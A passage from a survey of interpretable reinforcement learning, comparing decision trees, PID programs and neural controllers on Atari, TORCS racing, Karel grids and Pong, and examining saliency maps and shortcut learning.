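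Their average scores show how much reward this last step can cost:

| Controller | Pole on a cart | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Readable tree made from a soft tree | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Tree cloned from the best controller | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

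Silva and colleagues' claim that their approach equals or outperforms a network on every task holds for the soft trees but not for the readable tree, which did far worse than the network on the lunar lander. The network itself scored well below 200, the score at which Kohler and colleagues count that task as solved.

In the wildfire task, where two drones have to stay above two spreading fires, the readable tree clearly beat the network. The tree never flies a drone south or east, because the simulated fires in training always spread from the southeast to the northwest. Someone reading the tree can therefore predict that it would lose a fire spreading the other way, which testing on more fires of the same kind would not have revealed.

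Another approach searches for the best tree of a given size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer argue that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Their method, OMDT, writes the task and the tree as a single optimisation problem. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, split this problem into rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then searches for the tree that chooses the best actions according to those values. Both methods need a finite list of states and the probability of every transition, as value iteration does.

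Xiong and colleagues evaluated trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests, on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states. After an hour, SPOT had a higher return than OMDT on five of them. A version of SPOT that started from a five-minute OMDT solution also beat OMDT on five, tied on one and lost on three. They describe this version as consistently better, but their results contradict that. On a task in which a tiger chases an antelope around a five-by-five grid, this version scored 0.65, compared with 0.81 for OMDT and 0.84 for SPOT without the head start.

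The tiger's tree is easy to read. It covers all 625 states with eight rules, some of which make the tiger wait or move vertically when the antelope is near the left wall. However, the experiments included no networks or distilled trees, so they do not measure how much direct training improves on distillation or how much the limit of seven tests lowers the reward.

Direct training also works for formulas. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wabartha and Pineau built a controller with a small set of linear formulas and a network that selects one of them at each step. With eight formulas, it scored at most 3% below an ordinary network on 57% of the simulated control tasks tested. With 64 formulas, the share of tasks rose to 78%.

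A person can print the eight formulas and watch which one is in use. In one maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two formulas to walk straight and between two others to turn. At the start of the run it used the turning formulas, and a video confirmed that it had begun facing the wrong way. But the network that selects the formula is as opaque as any other neural network, and Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their method does not show why a particular formula is selected.

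### Getting more from fewer tests

If a tree can have only a few tests, it matters where they go. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) distils a network that heats a simulated building. The network chooses one of five power levels based on the hour, the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest comfortable temperature. The reward penalises discomfort and the cost of electricity.

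Earlier methods distilled networks into full soft trees, in which every branch has the same depth. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead start with one test and repeatedly add another at the leaf that differs most from the teacher. They compared the two designs with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, training on two months of data and evaluating on 14 other days. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size, and they approached it with fewer tests. Fixing each test before adding the next also made training more stable.

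The test conditions are familiar, since the test days involve the same building and the same four variables. Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that a tree with fewer tests is easier to interpret, but they did not check this with users. The assumption is more plausible here than in most tasks, because a homeowner can understand a test on the outdoor temperature.

Another approach is to distil a network into a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026) did this with trees of up to 1,024 leaves in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a preprint under revision. Their most successful method counts how often a run visits each part of the tree and removes the least visited parts. A rarely visited branch may still prevent a crash, so the method runs the pruned tree again and reverses the cut if the reward has fallen too far. It records each accepted change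 and its measured effect, so a reader can trace how the final tree was produced.

How much a tree could be pruned without losing reward varied by task. On the pole task, pruning a tree from eight leaves to six did not reduce its reward. On the continuous-thrust lunar lander, the original tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, while pruned versions scored 163.5 with 126 leaves, 206.4 with 32 and 168.2 with 31. The apparent recovery at 32 leaves may be chance, because scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 91 to 164. To guard against such chance results, Kohler and colleagues reran their best controllers on 100 new episodes.

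Even before pruning, the trees lost a lot of reward on the harder robot tasks. On HalfCheetah, the teacher scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. Kohler and colleagues count this task as solved at 3,000, about a third of that teacher's score. But on the standard lunar lander, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

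### Explaining the network or replacing it

A tree that outperforms its teacher is a good replacement but an imperfect explanation, because the two must act differently in some states. DAgger and VIPER are also better suited to producing replacements than explanations. DAgger collects the states that the student visits, but to explain the network, the tree must agree with it in the states that the network visits. VIPER gives little weight to states where a mistake loses little reward, so its tree may disagree with the network in most of those states, as it did in the pole example.

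A controller's fidelity to its teacher can fail to predict its reward. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one controller agrees with the teacher in nearly every state but earns nothing because it errs at the critical moment, while another disagrees in a substantial share of states and earns almost the full reward.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports a milder version of this in two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which chooses actions using weighted sums, matched its network's action in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree matched its network's action in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network. That tree is good enough to play Road Runner, but it would often be wrong as an explanation of the network.

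Even perfect agreement would not establish why the network acts as it does. If two variables always move together in training, a tree may test one while the network relies on the other, and the two will agree until new conditions separate the variables. Researchers found such a dependence in agents trained on Pong. Likewise, a proof about the tree protects the user only if the tree, rather than the network, is in control.

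Qian and Zhao's trees also show that a person can follow a rule without understanding it. The network condenses the screen into 16 numbers, which the tree's tests use. The first test in one of the Ms. Pac-Man trees is whether number 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the tree's actions from such tests, which doesn't require knowing what number 12 measures. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the numbers have no explicit meaning. The tree also doesn't fully replace the network, because the network's image-processing layers still have to compute the 16 numbers.

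## Simulated car racing: written programs and networks on unseen tracks

Kohler and colleagues trained and tested each controller on the same game, so they could not check whether readable controllers cope better with new conditions. Racing allows a direct test because a controller can train on one track and drive on another. Verma, Murali and colleagues ran this test on short programs and neural networks in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The programs finished all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. In 2025, another group trained networks with a reward that favoured caution, and these networks finished the same four tracks. The group argued that the original programs had generalised because they drove slowly.

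### A grammar of PID controllers

The races took place in TORCS, an open-source driving simulator. At each step, the controller received readings from 29 sensors and set the car's acceleration and steering.

Verma and colleagues restricted their programs to combinations of PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller keeps a measured quantity close to a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Its output is the sum of three terms. The proportional term grows with the current error, which is the target minus the latest reading. The integral term adds up recent errors, so a small but persistent error still leads to a correction. The derivative term depends on how fast the reading is changing and reduces the output when the reading is already moving quickly towards the target.

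A grammar defines which programs are permitted. A program can be a single PID controller or use if-then-else conditions to switch between several. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of sensor readings is above zero, and conditions can be joined with "and" or "or". The grammar treats each controller's target as a known constant, and the search determines which sensors to use, when to switch and how much weight to give each term.

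### Searching for the program nearest to a network

A slight change to a program can turn a good lap into a crash, so searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly. Verma and colleagues first trained a neural controller with DDPG, in which one network estimates action values and another learns to choose actions with high values. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), then looked for a program that imitated the network choosing the actions.

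NDPS starts by recording a lap driven by the teacher. It generates a pool of programs that imitate the teacher's actions on that lap, runs each in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then improves this program in rounds. In each round, the program drives a lap and the teacher labels the situations it reaches, as in DAgger. NDPS then generates programs with a similar structure, trying shorter ones first, and adjusts their constants to match the teacher's actions as closely as possible. The closest match becomes the new program. The search ends when a round does not increase the reward.

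Verma and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, limiting each search to 12 hours. Without a teacher, the search found a slow program for the easier training track and none that could finish the harder one. Without the extra laps, or without the PID grammar, it found no program that could complete a lap of either track. The programs' success therefore depended partly on human knowledge that PID control suits driving.

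### A controller that uses two of 29 sensors

On the harder training track, Aalborg, NDPS found this rule for acceleration:

acceleration = 3.97 (T − r₁) + 0.01 Σ (T − rᵢ) + 48.79 (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ is the latest reading of engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, r₂ is the reading before it, and the sum covers the last five readings. The target T is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

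If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40 and the car is exactly in the centre, the proportional term is 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159, the integral term is 0.002 and the derivative term is zero. The output is 0.161, so the car speeds up gently. At the same steady speed away from the centre, the target is 0.40 and the output is zero. If the car is in the centre but the engine speed has just risen from a steady 0.39 to 0.40, the derivative term is −0.488 and the output falls to −0.33.

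The steering rule is a single PID controller that keeps the car close to the centre of the track. The two rules use only two of the 29 available sensors, engine speed and position. Neither sensor measures the road ahead, so the program cannot slow down before a bend.

The position scale runs from −1 to 1, so the central band is a thousandth of the track's width, and the lower target probably applies nearly all the time. The program for the easier track has the same structure, but its targets are 0.64 and 0.60. Engine speed also depends on the gear, so the targets do not translate directly into road speed. A reader can still see that each program aims for a nearly fixed engine speed, higher for the easier track.

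### Results on the training tracks and elsewhere

The networks were faster than the programs on the training tracks. On the easier track, the network's average lap took 54 seconds and the program's took 61 seconds. On Aalborg, the network took 1 minute 49 seconds and the program took 2 minutes 38 seconds. The programs also earned less reward than the networks on the three classic control problems in the study.

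Verma and colleagues then ran the controllers from each training track on two new tracks of comparable difficulty. The networks crashed after 1,608 to 3,232 metres, while the programs completed the races. The programs also steered more smoothly. On the training tracks, their steering varied about a quarter as much as the networks' did.

In another test, the engine-speed and position sensors sometimes returned no reading. With these sensors blocked half the time on Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres before crashing and the network drove 71, even though the program had no other sensors to rely on. But a slower car also has more time to recover from a bad reading, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the program's form.

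### A proof that can be checked by hand

Verma and colleagues used standard verification software to prove that the acceleration rule is smooth. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

The program is short enough to check this by hand. With changes that small, the derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293 and the proportional term by 3.97 × 0.006 = 0.024. If the car also enters or leaves the central band, the target changes by 0.04, which adds 0.159 through the proportional term and 0.002 through the integral term. The total is 0.478, just below the stated limit.

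They also proved that the acceleration output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal readings, but acknowledged that this is not very useful in TORCS because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway. They did not attempt the same proofs for the network, which had three layers of 600 units and was much larger than the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex had handled.

Smoothness does not guarantee that the car stays on the road, just as the proofs about single advisories in collision avoidance did not guarantee a safe encounter.

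### More runs, and more failures

The 2018 comparison used only three trained networks per track. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested a new method, PROPEL, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. NDPS imitates a fixed teacher, which may drive in a way that no permitted program can reproduce. PROPEL instead starts from a program, adds a network's output to the program's, and trains the network to improve the combined result. It then searches for a program that imitates the combination and repeats the process with the new program.

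The programs from NDPS crashed on their own training tracks exactly as often as their teachers, in 24% to 92% of runs depending on the track. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs when PROPEL started from a very slow handwritten PID controller that never crashed. When it started from trained networks instead, its programs crashed in 68% and 92% of runs on the two hardest tracks, so much of its reliability came from the handwritten controller.

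Testing each track's controllers on the other four gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. PROPEL's programs finished the test track in at least half of the runs for ten of these pairs, and the networks did so for two. This comparison overstates the difference in generalisation, because eight of the networks' 18 failures came from networks trained on the two hardest tracks, where most runs had not learned to complete a lap. On the other 12 pairs, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two.

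PROPEL can also produce decision trees. On the three easier training tracks, the trees were about as fast as the networks and much faster than the programs. They succeeded in three of the same 12 pairs, compared with two for the networks. If readability itself helped controllers generalise, we might expect the trees to do better. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that driving slowly mattered more than readability.

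### Rewarding caution

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this idea by training slower networks. In their reward for each step, V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre:

reward = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. Every term is proportional to speed, so the reward per unit of speed is β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|. At an angle of 20 degrees and a distance of 0.2 from the centre, this is 0.40 with the original reward and −0.07 with the cautious one. The original reward therefore encourages the car to go faster in this position, while the cautious one penalises speed until the car straightens up.

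The table compares the average lap times. The figures for the programs and for the original reward come from Verma and colleagues' 2018 paper.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (harder training track) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
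| Alpine 2 (unseen) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 |

Of the cautious networks that had learned the easier training track, 76% finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. All those that had learned Aalborg finished both its test tracks and were, on average, faster than the program on all three tracks. These results refute the claim that neural networks cannot generalise to these tracks.

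The percentages exclude the many training runs that failed. Only 13 of the 30 runs on the easier track produced a network that could complete a lap, and only 4 of 15 did on Aalborg. The perfect result for Aalborg therefore comes from four networks. If each had only a 60% chance of finishing a new track, all four would still finish it about one time in eight.

A designer can find and discard the failed runs by testing them on the training track, although this wastes computing time. The three or four networks that learned the easier track but crashed on an unseen one are more worrying, because they would have passed that test.

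Rajabpour and colleagues did not retrain the networks with the original reward, so other differences in training may also have contributed to the improvement. They suspect that faster programs, if a search found them, would also fail to generalise, but they did not test this. The results from 2018 and 2019 offer some support. PROPEL's programs for Aalborg took 2:27 per lap, faster than the 2018 program, but crashed in most runs on Alpine 2, which the 2018 program had finished. However, the 2019 controllers also had a brake, and the 2018 study had far fewer runs.

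Besides slowing down, a network can generalise in racing by adapting to new conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten (2026) trained a single network to do this without being told what the conditions were. He reports that it generalised reliably to unfamiliar cars in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator.

### Why a larger grid can look the same

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined LEAPS, a method Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2021. LEAPS writes programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs can contain loops and conditions, but they can only check whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether the current cell has a marker.

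LEAPS first trains a network to represent each program as a list of numbers, so that programs with similar behaviour have similar lists. It then searches these lists for one that decodes into a program that earns a high reward. In the original comparison, its programs did better than neural networks when the grid grew from 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells to 100 by 100.

One of those networks received the whole grid as input. Another received only the robot's immediate surroundings but was recurrent, meaning that it carried information forward from earlier steps. Rajabpour and colleagues instead trained a simple network without recurrence on the immediate surroundings and the robot's last action. The last action helps when two situations look identical, such as going up and going down a staircase. These are the average scores on the large grid, where 1 is the maximum:

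| Task | LEAPS program | Network with whole grid | Recurrent network | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escaping a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Marking four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network scaled perfectly on four of the five tasks, and LEAPS on only two. The choice of inputs explains much of this. A network that receives the whole grid has never encountered most of the patterns in a large grid. If the network receives only the neighbouring cells, a corridor in a large maze is the same as one in a small maze, so the network can learn a rule such as following the right-hand wall.

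The trained network has only 80 possible inputs, because four yes-or-no readings have 16 combinations and there are five possible last actions. Running it on all 80 would give a short table of its behaviour. Value tables normally don't generalise, but this one would reproduce the network's performance on a grid of any size, because the inputs leave out everything that depends on the grid's size. In these tasks, restricting the inputs made the controller both readable and able to generalise.

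The recurrent network had similarly restricted inputs but still failed, often even on the small grids, so limiting the inputs was not enough. The controller also had to be easy to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave the new networks other advantages by searching over many training settings and, in three of the tasks, training from every possible starting arrangement.

### Parking in a tighter gap

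In the parking task, a car has to get out of a space between two parked cars, which are 12 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs are state machines, in which each mode has one fixed action and a simple condition triggers the switch to another mode. One mode might drive forward and to the left until the car in front is within 0.3 units, and the next might reverse to the right. Repeating these two modes gradually gets the car out of the space.

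Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks and tested each from 100 starting positions. The state machines succeeded in 26% of attempts with the training gaps and 16% with the tighter ones. The networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. The state machines' success rate fell less, but mostly because it started lower, and the two kinds of controller were about equally unreliable with the tighter gaps.

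The best state machines and the best networks differed more. Only two state machines succeeded from every starting position with the training gaps, and both also did so with the tighter gaps. Six networks had a perfect record with the training gaps, but none of them did with the tighter ones. This is the best evidence for programs in these experiments, although it depends on two successes.

### Finding a controller that exists

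A network could represent a good parking strategy, and Rajabpour and colleagues point out that even a decision tree could if its inputs included the last action. But their training did not produce a network that worked reliably in the tighter gaps.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a 2026 version of their study, extends this into a general explanation. A type of controller can generalise only if it can represent a solution that works in the new conditions and the training method can find that solution. In the racing, grid and parking tasks, the programming languages could express roughly the same solutions as the networks. The cautious reward and the restricted inputs changed which of these solutions training found.

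A programming language can also exclude the best solution. *DiPRL* (2026) notes that its method for learning readable programs may produce a worse program if the task needs loops and the language has none. But restricting the language can also make a good solution easier to find, as the PID grammar did in racing. Any benefit from the restriction therefore depends on whether it suits the task.

Rajabpour and colleagues wanted a task in which networks would struggle to represent or learn the solution at all, so they designed a maze with corridors two cells wide. Following a wall doesn't work in this maze, and the controller has to remember where it has been. FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a working controller after 21 rounds. The program uses breadth-first search, which explores all cells one step away, then all cells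 two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

This program solved all ten test mazes at both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells. A recurrent network, trained 30 times on the small mazes, averaged only 0.09 and 0.11. Because the network had not learned the small mazes, its failure on the large ones is almost no evidence about generalisation.

The comparison was also unfair. The instructions given to the language model explained how to get the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the program used these positions to plan its whole route before moving. The network apparently received only the neighbouring cells. Rajabpour and colleagues had criticised earlier studies for giving networks and programs different inputs, but they did the same here, this time to the program's advantage. A fair test would either give the network the full map or limit the program to the neighbouring cells.

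The readable form has one clear benefit in this task. A person who recognises breadth-first search in the code knows that it will find a route in any maze that has one, as long as the map is correct. Tests on ten mazes could not establish that. Reading the code also shows that the program doesn't properly mark its starting cell as visited, a harmless mistake that only makes it examine that cell twice.

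### Controllers written by language models

Researchers have since increasingly used language models to write controllers, often with more information than a network would normally receive. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the programs can read the environment's complete state and call a ready-made path-finding function. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), the coding agent reads the environment's source code. These may be good ways to build controllers, but if such a program outperforms a network, the extra information could be the reason.

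In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave the language model the positions, sizes and velocities of objects, but not the rules of the environment or a demonstration. The model revised its program after each attempt. The programs outscored neural networks on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three, usually after under 60,000 steps of practice, compared with 20 million for the networks. The paper reports the best episode in each run, which makes the programs look more dependable than they were, because 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run.

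Three programs learned to play Flappy Bird, a game in which the player flaps to keep a bird between pipes, and then faced eight changes to its physics and layout as a test of generalisation. All three survived the full 20,000 steps without adjustment when gravity was stronger, when gravity increased partway through, when drag depended on speed, and when the gaps between pipes were narrower.

When a program failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept its structure and refitted only its numerical constants in the changed game. This often let the program survive again. It did not work when gravity was reversed, because the bird then needed a different strategy, which no choice of constants could produce.

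## Pong: an agent that followed its opponent instead of the ball

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other player misses. The first to reach 21 points wins. Researchers train programs, called agents, to play against an opponent built into the game. An agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

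Many agents easily beat Pong's built-in opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such agents relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agents could not return the ball. The agents' scores had not revealed this reliance, and a common method of explaining a network's decisions had made their play look sound.

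### Learning Atari games from the screen

The deep Q-network, which Raghu and colleagues later used for sepsis, first appeared in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where it learned to play games from raw screen pixels. By 2015 its developers had applied it to 49 Atari 2600 games (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The network received four consecutive frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. It passed them through three convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the picture.

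*Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the same design and training procedure worked for many games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. Researchers tested each network on the game it had trained on, so a high score showed that the network could handle new screens from that game, but not which features of the screen it relied on.

### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is a picture laid over the screen that highlights the areas with the most influence on a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the screen, running the network again and measuring how much its output changed. If z is the network's score for an action before the blurring and z′ is the score afterwards, the saliency of the patch is

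S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

where the sum is over all actions. Suppose the scores for moving up and down are 2.0 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1.0 and 1.5, the ball's saliency is 1. If blurring an empty corner changes only the first score, to 1.9, the corner's saliency is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for patches across the whole screen. For a network that outputs action values, one can use the fall in the value instead, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes.

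These maps can show that an agent has learned the wrong rule. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to predict an expert's moves and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the answer. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested. In a survey of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

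This test was fairly easy because the added pixels had no proper role in the game, so any highlight on them was suspicious. A highlight on an opponent's paddle looks normal, since the paddle is part of the game.

### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Pong with PPO, a method that adjusts the controller directly instead of deriving it from action values. The networks scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random actions. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player would watch.

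Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as before. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play. Deep Q-networks had similar drops.

The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. To measure how closely it tracks the ball, Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean an exact linear relationship. An agent that matches the opponent's height will therefore usually be close to the ball's height. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

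Hiding the opponent is not conclusive evidence by itself, because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training and a network might fail on it for some other reason. A better test keeps both paddles visible but stops the opponent from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that follows the ball should have no trouble with this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that under this change a deep Q-network's score fell from 19 to −15 and a PPO network's from 18 to −15. A third agent, trained with the IMPALA method and a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

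Both of these studies came from the same university, but Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already noticed the problem independently in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They built their own version of Pong and trained a small network against an opponent that always tracked the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the network often beat this opponent. But it did no better than random actions against a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the network was using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues overlook this work when they describe the problem as previously unknown.

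### Why the map looked right

The saliency maps may have correctly shown which parts of the screen the network used, but they didn't show how it used them. For example, a network might wait until the ball is moving towards it and then move its paddle to the height of the opponent's. Blurring the ball or either paddle would change the network's output, so all three would appear on the map. A network that follows the ball and aims away from the opponent could produce the same map.

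Greydanus and colleagues had obtained a very different map from another successful Pong agent. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited this particular opponent. They were right to suspect that the agent depended on the opponent, but they did not test this by changing how the opponent played. Their agent also had a memory of earlier frames, so blurring the ball in the current frame would not have removed all the information the agent had stored about the ball.

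### Objects, relations and a readable rule

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building a controller whose intermediate steps have names. They call it a successive concept bottleneck agent. It works in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, such as the ball and the two paddles. For each one it gives properties such as position, previous position, size and colour.
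2. A set of fixed formulas computes relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
3. A decision tree chooses an action by comparing properties and relations with thresholds.

The lists of objects and relations are the bottlenecks, because they are the tree's only inputs. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on the relations and then distilled it into the tree with VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

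In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. Anyone who knows the game can see that this rule is odd. It was a reason to suspect that the pixel-based networks had learned the same rule, and the tests with a hidden or motionless opponent then provided evidence that they had. The tree alone could not have established this, because it imitates a different network with different inputs.

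The tree was readable but still learned a bad rule. It also scored no better than random play when the opponent was hidden. Kohler and colleagues' best compromise for Pong was also a tree, but its score in the ordinary game cannot show whether it follows the ball.

### Removing the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the controller by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new controller, which had no access to the opponent's position, played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

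| Controller | Average score in ordinary Pong |
|---|---|
| Network that receives pixels | 16.4 |
| Concept-bottleneck tree, opponent included | 17.2 |
| Concept-bottleneck tree, opponent removed | 17.5 |

The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the correction did not measurably lower the score. This is a little surprising, because a good player would want to know where the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can win without that information by returning steep shots that are hard to catch.

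Other agents received an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. These agents did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also made the start of training easier, reducing the time needed to win a point from about 2,230 steps for a player acting at random to about 820.

Human guidance did not always raise the score. In Boxing, removing concepts that seemed unimportant coincided with a fall from 97.1 to 69.0. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive young kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so the unguided controllers stayed on the bottom floor and did that. An extra reward for approaching the young kangaroo led them to complete the level and raised the average score from 2,777 to 4,050. The game's own reward had encouraged the unwanted behaviour in Kangaroo, whereas in Pong the reward was fine but the agent had found a rule that earned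 it only against one kind of opponent. Delfosse and colleagues relate the Pong case to what others call goal misgeneralisation.

### Testing an explanation by changing the game

The Pong experiments apply a general test. If someone claims that an agent responds to a particular object, a researcher can change that object in the game and check whether the agent behaves as the claim predicts. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that few researchers did this. Of 46 claims about Atari agents that 11 papers based on saliency maps, only three had further experimental support.

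Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own using versions of two games whose state they could edit. The first concerned Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Skilled agents often make a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. A saliency map highlighted such a tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they reflected the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the highlight did not move with it. The highlighting remained different even when they also reflected the ball and paddle. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the general claim was wrong, although the agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one place.

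The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent earned less in every case, but the map barely changed. For one type of saliency map, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it showed almost nothing about how much a false score would reduce the agent's reward.

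Atrey and colleagues found almost no correlation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had also seemed brighter than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for danger. When they moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments show that a plausible reading of a map can fail a simple test, but they used a single training method and two games, so they do not show how often such readings are wrong.

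### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues applied this kind of test to many more games. They edited the console's memory to create variations that should be no harder for a person, and ran trained agents on them without further training. The table gives some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
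| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, so stopping the traffic should make the game trivial. About 130 people played 15 of the games, each with one variation. Their average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

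Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so that proportion is not an estimate of how often networks fail. In the wider set of variations, some scores rose. For example, when the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, the deep Q-network's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. The people also had an advantage over the networks because only they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version.

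A lower score does not always mean that an agent relied on a shortcut like the one in Pong. Kangaroo agents that earn their points by punching monkeys will lose those points when there are no monkeys. This confirms that they had not learned to reach the young kangaroo, but it does not show that they had misread the screen. The colour changes are easier to interpret because the rules and the available points stay the same.

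### Supplying the right objects and relations

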